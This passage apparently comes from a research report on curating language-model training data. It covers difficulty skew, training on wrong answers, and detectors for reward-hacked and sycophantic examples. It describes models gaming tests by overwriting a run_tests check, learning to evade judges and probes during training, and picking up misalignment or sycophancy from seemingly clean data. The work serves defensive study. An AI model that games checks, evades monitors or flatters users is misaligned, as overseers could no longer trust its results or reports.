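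Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a popular set of this kind in *DART-Math*. Its developers had sampled new answers to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems, but 51.1% of those problems got no new correct answer. Answers to problems at that level made up only 10.5% of the new examples.

To find out whether this matters, Tong and colleagues built two training sets of about 590,000 examples each. One used ordinary rejection sampling. For the other, they kept sampling until each problem had a number of correct answers in proportion to its difficulty, with up to 192 for the hardest. They fine-tuned four models on each set:

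| Model | MATH score, ordinary sampling | MATH score, weighted towards hard problems | Average change on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 45.5 | +4.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 46.6 | +4.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 53.6 | +1.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 56.1 | +0.8 |

The sets are nearly the same size, so the gains come from which examples they contain. For the two weaker models, changing the mix added about 7 points on MATH. On GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems, both models lost about a point. The stronger models gained little on average, and Tong and colleagues suspect that they had already learned most of what these problems could teach them during pretraining.

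The skew can grow if a model trains repeatedly on its own verified answers. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) ran several rounds of this training and found that progress stopped after about the third. The models' own answers were shorter than those in the original data and covered fewer difficult problems. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models performed worse than they had after training on the original data. When the researchers added a reference solution for each problem the model had failed, results improved for every number of attempts they tested.

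More recent work also generally favours hard problems. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) compares three mixes of training problems for teaching a model to formulate optimisation problems, and reports the best results when half of the training problems were hard. Favouring easy ones lowered scores most on the harder benchmarks. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a recipe for reasoning data that discards the easier cluster of problems from every source. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that selecting questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's response, improved average scores by 4–6% over random selection.

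However, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can improve at maths without fine-tuning on any hard problems. The researchers took problems that a model could already solve at least seven times out of eight, which gave them 444 problems for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 643 for the 14-billion-parameter version. They sampled many long answers to each problem from a teacher model and fine-tuned the model on them. The improvement on maths benchmarks closely matched that from a similar number of examples drawn from 3,000 random problems. In a separate test, 500 problems with up to 128 answers each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with up to four.

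Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to reason step by step with what it already knows. If so, easy problems can teach it well enough. Hard problems should matter more when they require methods the model hasn't learned, which fits the larger gains of the weaker models in the table. The skew probably poses little risk to a developer fine-tuning a strong model on familiar kinds of maths. The risk is greater with a weaker model or an unfamiliar task.

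### What wrong answers still teach

If the teacher has no correct answer to a hard problem, an honest attempt that fails might still be worth training on. Yu and colleagues tested this with 48,000 answers, sixteen to each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained some models only on the 22,222 answers that reached the correct result, and others only on the 25,778 that did not. On maths benchmarks, the models trained on wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones.

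This comparison is confounded because the problems differ as well as the answers. Hard problems produce more wrong answers, so the wrong set contains more hard problems and the correct set more easy ones. The harder problems may have partly compensated for the mistakes. But a developer who has hard problems and no correct solutions can only train on this same combination of hard problems and wrong answers.

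A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 512 correct answers averaged 20.4% on five maths tests. Adding five wrong answers for each correct one raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct answers grew.

The results for Countdown itself are much less encouraging. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used a version of the game without the editable test. They trained three small models on 7,131 wrong answers that followed the rules of the game, and compared them with models trained on the same number of correct answers. The models trained on wrong answers reached 16–21% accuracy, and those trained on correct answers reached 34–38%. The untrained models had scored zero without worked examples in the prompt, so the models did learn from wrong answers, but only about half as much as from correct ones.

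The difference between tasks may depend on how much of a wrong answer is correct. A long solution to a maths problem can have good steps and one arithmetic error. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong maths answers from the Gemma model they used as a teacher, and six had only minor problems. They also read ten correct answers, of which four were fundamentally flawed despite reaching the right number. Countdown needs an exact sequence of operations, so a failed attempt gives a model less correct work to learn from.

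Chandra and colleagues also had a teacher model write thoroughly bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. A small model that scored 12% on MATH before fine-tuning scored 23% after training on correct answers, 18% when a quarter of the answers were thoroughly bad, and 8% when all of them were. Training only on the thoroughly bad solutions therefore lowered the score, although training on ordinary wrong answers had raised it to 19%.

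Results from other experiments span a similar range. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student averaged 53.5% after training on only a weaker teacher's correct answers and 50.3% after training on only its wrong ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), training a still-unreliable model on more of its own error-ridden sums made it worse at long addition. A model can learn little from a wrong sum that shows no intermediate reasoning.

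Guha and colleagues tested whether checking answers improves training data. They generated 63,200 answers to maths questions and compared several ways of choosing half of them. Models trained on all the answers averaged 65.6 on maths benchmarks, those trained on a random half averaged 64.8, and those trained on a half verified by a GPT model averaged 61.4. The verified half may have contained fewer hard questions than the random half, or the verifier may have made mistakes. No method of filtering answers in maths, code or science was clearly better than keeping them all.

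None of this is a good argument for keeping gamed solutions. The wrong answers in these experiments were mostly sincere attempts with varied mistakes. A gamed trace may also start with sincere attempts, as in the puzzle with the target of 57, but it ends with the same successful trick as many others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned that trick from training data in which about one trace in eighty used it.

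The evidence suggests filtering honest failures less strictly. In the worked example, filtering removes 300 hard problems because the teacher's answers failed the automatic check. Keeping those answers and deleting only the gamed ones would raise the number of hard examples from 800 to 1,100. This seems worth trying for maths problems with long written solutions. For short answers or puzzles like Countdown, new correct solutions would be much better.

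### Sampling another answer

The obvious way to replace a gamed answer is to keep its problem and ask the teacher again, since a model that cheated once may solve the problem honestly on the next attempt. This is an easy way to build set C, because the replacements come from the same teacher as the other examples.

How cheap it is depends on the chance of success. If each attempt yields an honest solution with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of getting at least one in k attempts is:

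1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 95% chance of at least one honest solution, a developer needs this many attempts:

| Honest success rate per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Resampling is probably harder than the 40% average honest success rate on the worked example's hard problems suggests. That average probably combines problems the teacher nearly always solves with others it almost never solves, and the problems that ended in gamed answers will mostly be ones it almost never solves.

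DART-Math shows how steeply the effort can rise when collecting correct answers to hard problems. With more than 100 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model found at least one correct answer to 90% of a sample of MATH problems. Collecting many answers to the hardest problems took far more work, and the dataset weighted towards hard problems required over 15 million attempts to reach the intended number of correct answers for 90% of its problems. Tong and colleagues went on to 95%, which took about 150 million attempts and the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might have been almost as good.

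It helps to make extra attempts only on the problems that need them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every problem 2 attempts, the unsolved ones another 10, and those still unsolved another 100. But according to an analysis in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), problems much too hard for the number of attempts are almost never solved, whatever the temperature (the setting that controls how varied the answers are).

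Ding and colleagues gave the model hints on the problems it had failed. A hint could be the final answer, a full or partial solution, or a stronger model's comments on the failed attempt. Their method improved on ordinary self-training and used less computation than unguided retries. It would suit Countdown well, since a simple program can find a valid expression by trying every combination, and the teacher would only need to explain how to reach it.

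A model given a hint may write reasoning that doesn't really lead to the answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) shows that final-answer scores can hide this. In its question-answering experiments, training on wrong intermediate steps paired with correct final answers gave the best final answers, but those models wrote less accurate intermediate steps than models trained on correct ones. A developer who wants people to be able to follow the model's reasoning needs to check the reasoning in hinted solutions as well as the answers.

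Adding a single answer per hard problem may also be too little. Tong and colleagues added one correct answer for each problem that ordinary sampling had missed and saw no significant improvement on MATH. Ding and colleagues did see a benefit from one reference solution per failed problem, possibly because their models had only a few answers to each of the other problems. One answer to a hard problem barely changes the mix when every easy problem has dozens.

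When gamed problems are resampled, the new attempts may also be gamed, which is mostly not a difficulty with ordinary maths problems. This only wastes attempts if the check is exact, but an imperfect check can let gamed solutions back into the set. Suppose the teacher solves a very hard problem honestly in 1% of attempts and games it in 50%, and the check misses one gamed answer in twenty. Out of 1,000 attempts, the developer accepts 10 honest solutions and 25 gamed ones. The ratio gets worse as problems get harder, and if a problem is impossible, every accepted answer is gamed.

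It is therefore better to remove the opportunity to cheat before sampling again. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the test in a read-only file, separate from the file the model may edit. If the final check also uses the original numbers and target, neither of the tricks in Countdown-Code can get a false solution into the training set. The teacher then has to solve the puzzle or fail openly, and when it fails, the developer can at least see which problems need a hint, a stronger teacher or a person to solve them.

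## Detector errors, strict thresholds and what a perfect filter misses

In Countdown-Code, a few lines of code could find every gamed trace without flagging an honest one. Most traits can't be checked this way, so a developer has to rely on a detector that makes mistakes. When the trait is rare, most of the deleted examples are clean, even with a good detector.

### Why a rare trait makes filtering wasteful

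Suppose that 187 of the 15,599 traces in Countdown-Code are gamed, and that the developer uses an ordinary detector that flags 95% of the gamed traces (its recall) and 5% of the honest ones (its false-positive rate). The filter then removes about 178 gamed traces and 771 honest ones, so about four in five deletions are mistakes.

Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. The table shows both thresholds, along with a second set of the same size in which half the examples are gamed. The detector is hypothetical in every column.

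| | 1.2% gamed | 1.2% gamed, stricter threshold | 50% gamed | 50% gamed, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed examples deleted | 178 | 131 | 7,410 | 5,460 |
| Clean examples deleted | 771 | 77 | 390 | 39 |
| Deletions that are mistakes | 81% | 37% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Gamed examples left | 9 | 56 | 390 | 2,340 |
| Contamination after filtering | 0.06% | 0.4% | 5% | 23% |

If p is the share of examples with the trait, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

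share of deletions that are mistakes = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]

This equals one half when p = f / (f + r). At the detector's original threshold, that happens when 5% of the examples have the trait, and below 5% most deletions are mistakes.

The original threshold removes 5% of the clean examples whether the trait is rare or common, but the amount of contamination it removes depends on how common the trait is. Losing a random 5% of 15,000 clean examples would probably do little harm, since Improta and colleagues removed 6% of a much larger set with no measurable loss of skill. But a detector's mistakes are rarely random. If it flags long, hesitant reasoning, many of the 771 honest traces it removes will come from hard problems, making those problems even scarcer in the data.

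The original threshold removes 47 more gamed traces than the stricter one, but also 694 more honest ones, or about 15 for each extra gamed trace. A person could instead read the 949 traces that the original threshold flags, 6% of the set, and put the honest ones back. This would be a good use of time when the trait is rare.

When half the data are gamed, the filter has much higher precision, but 5% of the examples it keeps are still gamed. That is about four times the share in the other set before any filtering. Precision is therefore a poor guide to whether the remaining data are safe to train on.

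### How good real detectors are

The assumed detector is roughly as good as a probe for gamed answers to LeetCode programming problems, described in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The probe was trained on data from models that had already learned to game those problems. On held-out answers, it had 92% recall and 92% precision, which together with its accuracy imply a false-positive rate of about 5–6%. However, nearly two fifths of those answers were gamed. If only 1.2% had been, its precision would have been about 17%.

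A developer may not have examples of the gaming they want to remove. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on general examples of deception and sycophancy, then tested it on the coding answers. The last two columns apply its measured error rates to the 15,599 traces:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Gamed traces deleted | Honest traces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 24 | 123 |
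| Middle | 51% | 9.6% | 95 | 1,480 |
| Loose | 88% | 39.7% | 165 | 6,119 |

The loose threshold was supposed to give a false-positive rate of 10%, based on data like the probe's training set, but the rate on coding answers was nearly four times as high. Developers should therefore measure false positives on the data they intend to filter. Labelling a few hundred random examples would be enough to notice an error this large.

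Language-model judges did better than this second probe. Kimi K2.5 found 87% of the gamed coding answers with a false-positive rate of 4.7%, while Qwen3 235B found 67% with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. But the gaming in these answers is visible in the code. Gaming is harder to detect when a model uses a shortcut and writes plausible reasoning to go with it.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied this harder case. Their maths and coding prompts contain hints that leak information about the correct answer. In the maths problems, the hint is disguised as a problem ID. To find out whether a model had relied on the hint, they replaced it with a wrong one. They labelled a response as gamed if the model was right with the correct hint and failed with the wrong one. Their third task consists of multiple-choice logic questions,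 which a model can get right by guessing. For these, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

Their detector uses gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more probable:

1. It adds small sets of trainable weights to the five layers that change the model's internal representations most.
2. It computes the gradient of each response with respect to those added weights.
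3. It compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers, called a fingerprint, and scales every fingerprint to the same length.
4. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and the cluster with more honest responses counts as the honest one.

Each response then gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(−d_gamed) / [exp(−d_gamed) + exp(−d_honest)]

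Here d_gamed and d_honest are the squared distances from the response's fingerprint to the centres of the two clusters. A higher score means the response looks more like gaming.

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared this with two other detectors. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at various points and makes the model answer immediately, since a model that copied its answer may not need the rest. The other is a language-model monitor that reads the full response. The table gives their F1 scores, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall):

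| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, early in training | 76–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |

The fingerprints were clearly the best of the three, but GPT-5.3 labelled the clusters, while the monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 or 72 billion parameters. A stronger monitor might have closed part of the gap.

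F1 scores also depend on how common the trait is. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the assumed detector has an F1 of 95% when half the data are gamed and 31% when 1.2% are. An F1 of 80% in these experiments therefore does not mean the method would work equally well on Countdown-Code.

The clustering method may work poorly on a set that is almost entirely honest. In the maths experiment, F1 fell to 16% once about 92% of the responses were gamed, which Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute to the method's tendency to form groups of similar size. An almost entirely honest set is just as unbalanced, so the method might well divide the honest examples in two and mark thousands of them for deletion. It is also slow, reportedly taking 2.8 minutes per response. At that speed, processing 15,599 responses one after another would take about a month.

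### Filtering with these detectors

To test the detectors as filters, Wang, Pham and colleagues trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning on the flawed tasks and stopped before gaming became dominant. They sampled new responses to the training problems and kept those with correct final answers. They then chose a subset with one of the detectors or at random, and fine-tuned the model on it.

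The table gives accuracy on the true task. For maths and code, a correct answer counts only if the model also passes the test with the wrong hint. For logic, the table gives ordinary test accuracy.

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
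| Fine-tuned after filtering with gradient fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning continued without filtering | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Trained without leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% | Not applicable |

Filtering with gradient fingerprints beat random selection by 5 to 7 points on all three tasks. The test sets are small, so the differences amount to about 22 maths problems, 20 coding problems and 12 logic questions. On the coding task, fine-tuning on data selected at random or by TRACE left the model worse than it had been before, so a developer with a poor detector would have done better to skip fine-tuning.

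The random selection is a useful control because it also discards examples. Unlike the set R defined earlier, however, it is drawn from the contaminated data and not from a repaired set. The 5 to 7 points therefore reflect both the benefit of removing gamed responses and any skill the model lost through filtering. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on honest responses to the same problems would have measured that loss.

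Of the maths responses that the fingerprints kept, 88% passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE. About one training response in eight was therefore still gamed. Fine-tuning still improved true accuracy from 30.5% to 37.1%, so the data did not have to be very clean to be useful in this experiment.

### How clean the remainder has to be

Emergent misalignment also seems to require a fair amount of bad data. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of 6,000 examples, it appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for insecure code, although the "toxic persona" feature already responded at 5%.

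These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a filter would have to be. If half the examples are bad and the detector has no false positives, reducing contamination to a level c requires a recall of (1 − 2c) / (1 − c). A recall of 67% would reduce contamination to 25%, and 95% would reduce it to 5%. Reaching the 1.2% in Countdown-Code would require a recall of nearly 99%.

Even 1.2% was too much in Countdown-Code, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went on to game most of its answers. The two experiments measured different things. Wang and colleagues asked 44 questions mostly unrelated to the training data, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the model used the trick from the training data on the same kind of puzzle. After fine-tuning, they also used reinforcement learning that rewarded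 the trick, so even occasional use could be reinforced.

A model can therefore score zero for broad misalignment and still have a problem. In another of the OpenAI experiments, reward hacking on real coding tasks caused no broad misalignment but increased deception and sabotage of oversight. A developer who plans further reinforcement learning should look for the specific behaviour that the next stage might reward and aim for much lower contamination than the OpenAI mixtures suggest.

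If broad misalignment is the main concern, fine-tuning on clean data afterwards may be easier than improving the detector. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 benign examples. That result doesn't show whether a similar number of examples would remove a learned way of gaming a test.

### When every flagged behaviour is gone

A filter can delete every bad answer and still leave data that teaches the trait. A 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini showed this on simple programming problems, each with one incorrect test. The researchers told the model to pass the tests, even by writing a special case for the incorrect one, and it gamed 28% of the problems.

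They sampled up to ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language-model judge to remove any remaining gamed solutions. They checked many answers by hand and deleted two or three that the judge missed. This left 146 examples with honest solutions. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples.

On new problems of the same kind, the model gamed more often than before. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, gaming decreased. Removing the instruction is the reverse of inoculation prompting, and it taught the model to behave without the instruction as it had behaved with it.

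The reasoning in the training examples probably explains much of the effect. In half of it, the model mentioned the tests. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers. It discussed changing the function to match a faulty test, then wrote a correct one. The filter kept this example because the final code was honest, but training on it also made the model more likely to discuss cheating.

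The same data increased gaming in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed more often before training. But in every model tested, removing the instruction from the training prompts led to more gaming than keeping it. The experiment covered only one type of problem and did not include training on the code without the reasoning, which would have been a good test of the explanation.

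Filtering the reasoning as well as the answer would remove more examples. Deleting every example that states an intention to pass the tests would remove about 47 of the 146, and deleting every example that mentions the tests would remove about 73. Many of the mentions are presumably harmless, since a competent programmer reads the tests too. Rewriting the suspicious reasoning, or training only on the final code, would keep the honest solutions.

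Sometimes no single answer contains anything to remove. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a student model with a misaligned teacher. The teacher had learned harmful behaviour on one narrow task, such as giving medical advice. The prompts used to train the student were benign, and the student wrote all the answers itself. The teacher only supplied the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote. This is on-policy distillation, and training minimises the average of:

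Σ [log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)]

The sum covers the tokens in an answer, each given the text before it. The student's answers gradually become more like what the teacher would have written.

Misalignment still transferred to the student. In an unfiltered run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rate of coherent, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 67%. To test whether this happened because the student occasionally wrote a bad answer and the teacher encouraged it, Askin and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check the student's answers and removed the misaligned ones before each update. This removed 15–20% of the answers, but after three passes through the prompts, the student was as misaligned as in the unfiltered run.

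Gemini may have missed some bad answers, but removing most of them should still have made a visible difference if they were the main cause. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher shifts the student's behaviour more broadly. Filtering out bad answers did not change the teacher's preferences about the innocent ones.

Changing the prompts helped more than filtering the answers. When maths problems replaced the everyday prompts, the Llama student reached only 24.5%, even though it trained on about six times as many samples. Replacing the teacher with an aligned one restored misaligned students to nearly their original behaviour. For a developer who suspects the teacher, the obvious remedy is a better teacher, since a stricter filter would mostly waste data.

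### Dropping answers during reinforcement learning

Deleting an example from a fixed dataset permanently removes its prompt and answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains, so dropping an answer affects one update and the model can still attempt the same prompt again.

Wong and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a form of reinforcement learning in which it wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. Training makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for its problem, and less probable if it is below. When a monitor flags an answer, screening leaves it out of both the average and the reward-based part of the update.

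Suppose two of the 16 answers are correct, four are gamed and ten are wrong. In the coding task, a correct or gamed answer earns 3.5 points and a wrong answer that runs earns 0.5. The average is 1.63, so a correct answer is 1.88 above it. Dropping the gamed answers lowers the average to 1.0, which puts a correct answer 2.5 above it and gives the correct answers a larger share of the credit.

If no answer is correct, dropping the gamed ones leaves 12 wrong answers with the same reward, and the model learns nothing about the problem from them. Filtering a fixed set loses hard problems in a similar way, but here the loss can be temporary. Training ran for about six and a half passes through the 992 problems, so the model could improve and solve the same problem on a later pass.

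#### Exact screening and its gap

The coding task has a simple loophole. The prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests will check its answer. If the answer defines its own function with that name, the new function replaces the real check. Without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the loophole in all ten runs.

Wong and colleagues then screened out every gamed answer, using exact labels in place of a detector. Gaming still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as gamed only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so screening kept them, and they earned the full reward. Training on these answers made the model replace the tests more often, including on problems it could not solve.

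Screening also kept failed attempts at gaming, where the code did not pass even the model's own tests. Screening removes a successfully gamed answer from the reward calculation but leaves the model about as likely to produce it, whereas a penalty makes it less likely.

The same gap could exist in a fixed dataset. A demonstration that solves the problem and also edits the test file would pass a filter that checks only the solution, and fine-tuning on it would teach the model to do both. The filter needs to check for the edit even when the solution is correct.

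#### Using a monitor with many false positives

To catch more of these related behaviours, Wong and colleagues recommend a looser threshold with higher recall, even if it flags many honest answers. They tried this in a medical chat task. Each training question includes the patient's suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, so sycophantic answers score higher than other wrong answers.

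At its original threshold, the probe caught only 18% of the sycophantic answers in a validation set and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones. Using it as a penalty during training did not reduce sycophancy. The looser threshold caught 75% of the sycophantic answers but wrongly flagged 48% of the honest ones. When Wong and colleagues combined this threshold with screening and easier training questions, sycophancy fell by 22.4% (apparently percentage points) compared with training without a monitor. Task performance, measured on questions without a suggested diagnosis, fell by 1.2% (apparently also percentage points).

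A loss of 1.2 points is small for such an inaccurate probe, but the easier questions may have improved performance and hidden part of the damage from false positives. In the coding task, models trained on easier problems scored about 4 points higher on the same test than those trained on harder ones, and without a monitor only 60% of their runs learned to game. This is a reason to be careful with advice to keep as many hard problems as possible, because a model can learn more from hard problems but is also more likely to game the ones it cannot solve.

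A high false-positive rate would probably do more harm in a fixed dataset than in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a 48% rate mostly means that the model learns from fewer answers at each step, and it writes more at the next one. The same rate would permanently remove about 2,900 examples from a fixed set of 6,000 clean demonstrations. The small loss in the medical task is therefore weak evidence that a developer can filter a fixed set this broadly.

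One advantage of a fixed set is that its examples cannot change in response to the filter. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn which gamed answers escape detection. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a language-model judge flagged, the share of gamed answers that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. These explanations made the judge slightly less accurate. Simulated monitors with random errors worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, presumably because random errors give the model no pattern to exploit.

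False positives can cause this kind of adaptation even when the model isn't gaming. In one run that used a loose probe as a penalty, the probe at first flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them honest. Over 400 steps, the model's internal representations changed until the probe flagged almost nothing. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known gamed answers, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. Screening with a probe did not cause this change in representations, although some models still learned to game in ways the probe had missed from the start.

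A developer with a fixed dataset could avoid most of these difficulties for the loophole in the coding task. A text search for a function named run_tests would find both the gamed answers and the correct ones that replace the tests. The developer could then delete that function from the correct answers and keep the solutions.

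## Agreeing answers: sycophancy and warranted agreement

A text search can't pick out sycophancy the way it can find a function named run_tests, because no phrase separates sycophancy from a correct confirmation, as the advice about savings and credit card debt showed. To filter agreement well, a developer needs to know whether the user is right, and sometimes what the model had reason to believe when it answered.

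### What a filter on agreement deletes

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort answers by whether the user's claim is correct and whether the model repeats it. Repeating a correct claim is genuine agreement, while repeating an incorrect one is sycophantic agreement if the model gives the right answer when the user suggests no answer. If it doesn't, it may not know the right answer. A model can also correct a user who is wrong or contradict one who is right.

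Suppose the user makes a claim in each of 1,000 training examples and is right in 700 of them. The table shows the original set and three things a developer might do with it. All counts are invented.

| | User right, answer agrees | User right, answer disagrees | User wrong, answer agrees | User wrong, answer disagrees | Share of users who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 680 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 70% |
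| Delete all agreement | 0 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 9% |
| Delete only sycophantic agreement | 680 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 78% |
| Replace sycophantic agreement with corrections | 680 | 20 | 0 | 300 | 70% |

Deleting every answer that agrees with the user removes 680 good answers to get rid of 100 bad ones. Every remaining answer contradicts the user, so a model could fit the data by always disagreeing.

A perfect sycophancy filter is much better, but it still changes how often users are right in the remaining data. It deletes a third of the examples in which the user is wrong, probably those with the most persuasive mistakes, since whoever wrote the answers went along with them. A filter that removes gamed solutions loses hard problems in a similar way. Replacing the sycophantic answers with corrections keeps those prompts.

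The share of users who are right matters because a model can do well on such data without checking any claims. If that share is q, always agreeing gives the correct verdict with probability q, and always disagreeing with probability 1 − q. The better of these two rules is right max(q, 1 − q) of the time, which is 70% in the original set and 78% after the perfect filter. The filter therefore leaves the model with slightly less to gain from checking the claim.

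Whether the user is right is a convenient but imperfect test of whether agreement is warranted. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time. Accepting a claim that a user quotes from a reliable textbook may be reasonable even if the claim is a misprint, but it is not reasonable to drop a well-supported answer for a user's bare guess, even if the guess happens to be right. A filter that compares answers with an answer key would delete the first example and keep the second.

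### When the user is always right

Two groups published papers called *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. Tan and colleagues ran the experiments with capitals and Spanish. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used a maths dataset in which every answer is correct and agrees with the user.

The questions are about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. In one example, a user studying number theory thinks the answer for 192 and 160 is 32 and asks whether this is correct. The response first calls the user's reasoning impeccable. It then works through the divisions, 192 = 160 × 1 + 32 and 160 = 32 × 5 + 0, and gets 32.

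Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 1,000 examples like this, with at least five training runs per condition. They measured maths skill by asking questions without a proposed answer, and sycophancy by proposing wrong answers and counting how often the model confirmed them. Their stated aim is to teach a model to solve the problems without teaching it to affirm an incorrect belief, but ordinary fine-tuning on this data teaches sycophancy.

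The rules "agree if the user is right" and "always agree" fit the training examples equally well. They differ only when the user is wrong, and the set has no such example. In the formula above, q is 1, so "always agree" is right on every example. The praise also comes before the calculation, so the model is trained to approve a number before checking it.

Filtering cannot fix this. A filter that deletes agreement would delete all 1,000 examples, including their worked solutions. A perfect filter for sycophantic agreement would delete none, because every confirmation is correct, so the model would become just as sycophantic as it would without the filter. Masking the opening praise and training only on the working seems worth testing instead. That would keep most of the maths and avoid training the model to approve early, although the working would still always end at the user's number.

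Inoculation prompting worked fairly well here. Most instructions that asserted the user was correct reduced sycophancy, both on these problems and on other tasks, usually with a small loss of skill at finding divisors. But the wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less so. When the training data was left alone and the model was warned afterwards that the user might be wrong, even the best of seven warnings reduced sycophancy only slightly.

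Models trained with instructions to praise the user ended up praising users less, but they went on agreeing with users' mistakes. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that praise and agreement have largely separate representations inside a model. Deleting gushing answers from the training data may therefore not reduce agreement with false claims.

### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

Anyone who reads a few examples from the maths dataset can see the problem. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case where reading the examples doesn't reveal the problem. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

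Their main subject was OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the training data and intermediate versions. The preference dataset has about 260,000 pairs:

- In 125,000 pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the preferred answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the rejected one.
- In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those of 23 open models.
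- The other 10,000 are conversations with several turns.

Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected with one of eleven messages, such as "Are you sure?", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12.5% before preference training and 31.6% after. Some of the messages cite an expert, a textbook or research, so by the standard of Shapira and colleagues, not every switch is plainly sycophantic.

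#### Looking for the bad examples

Blank and colleagues first searched the 10,000 longer conversations for users pushing back. A broad keyword list flagged 2,453 of them, mostly by mistake, because it matched "no" in stories and "again" in song titles. Narrower patterns left 257, and a language model picked out 11 that concerned facts. None of the 11 showed sycophantic agreement.

Claude Sonnet 5 then judged all 259,786 pairs without being shown which answer was preferred. For each pair, it assessed whether the user had expressed a view, whether the view was true, and how far each answer endorsed it. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%).

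The most informative pairs are those in which one answer endorses the user's view and the other resists it. The reported totals and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | User's view true | User's view false |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answer preferred | 1,290 | 400 |
| Disagreeing answer preferred | 190 | 3,360 |

So the preferences mostly favour the correct answer. Agreement wins 87% of the time when the user is right and 11% when the user is wrong. If a developer deleted every pair in the top row, they would remove about three warranted agreements for each sycophantic one, and disagreement would win in every remaining pair.

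#### Scoring and deleting pairs

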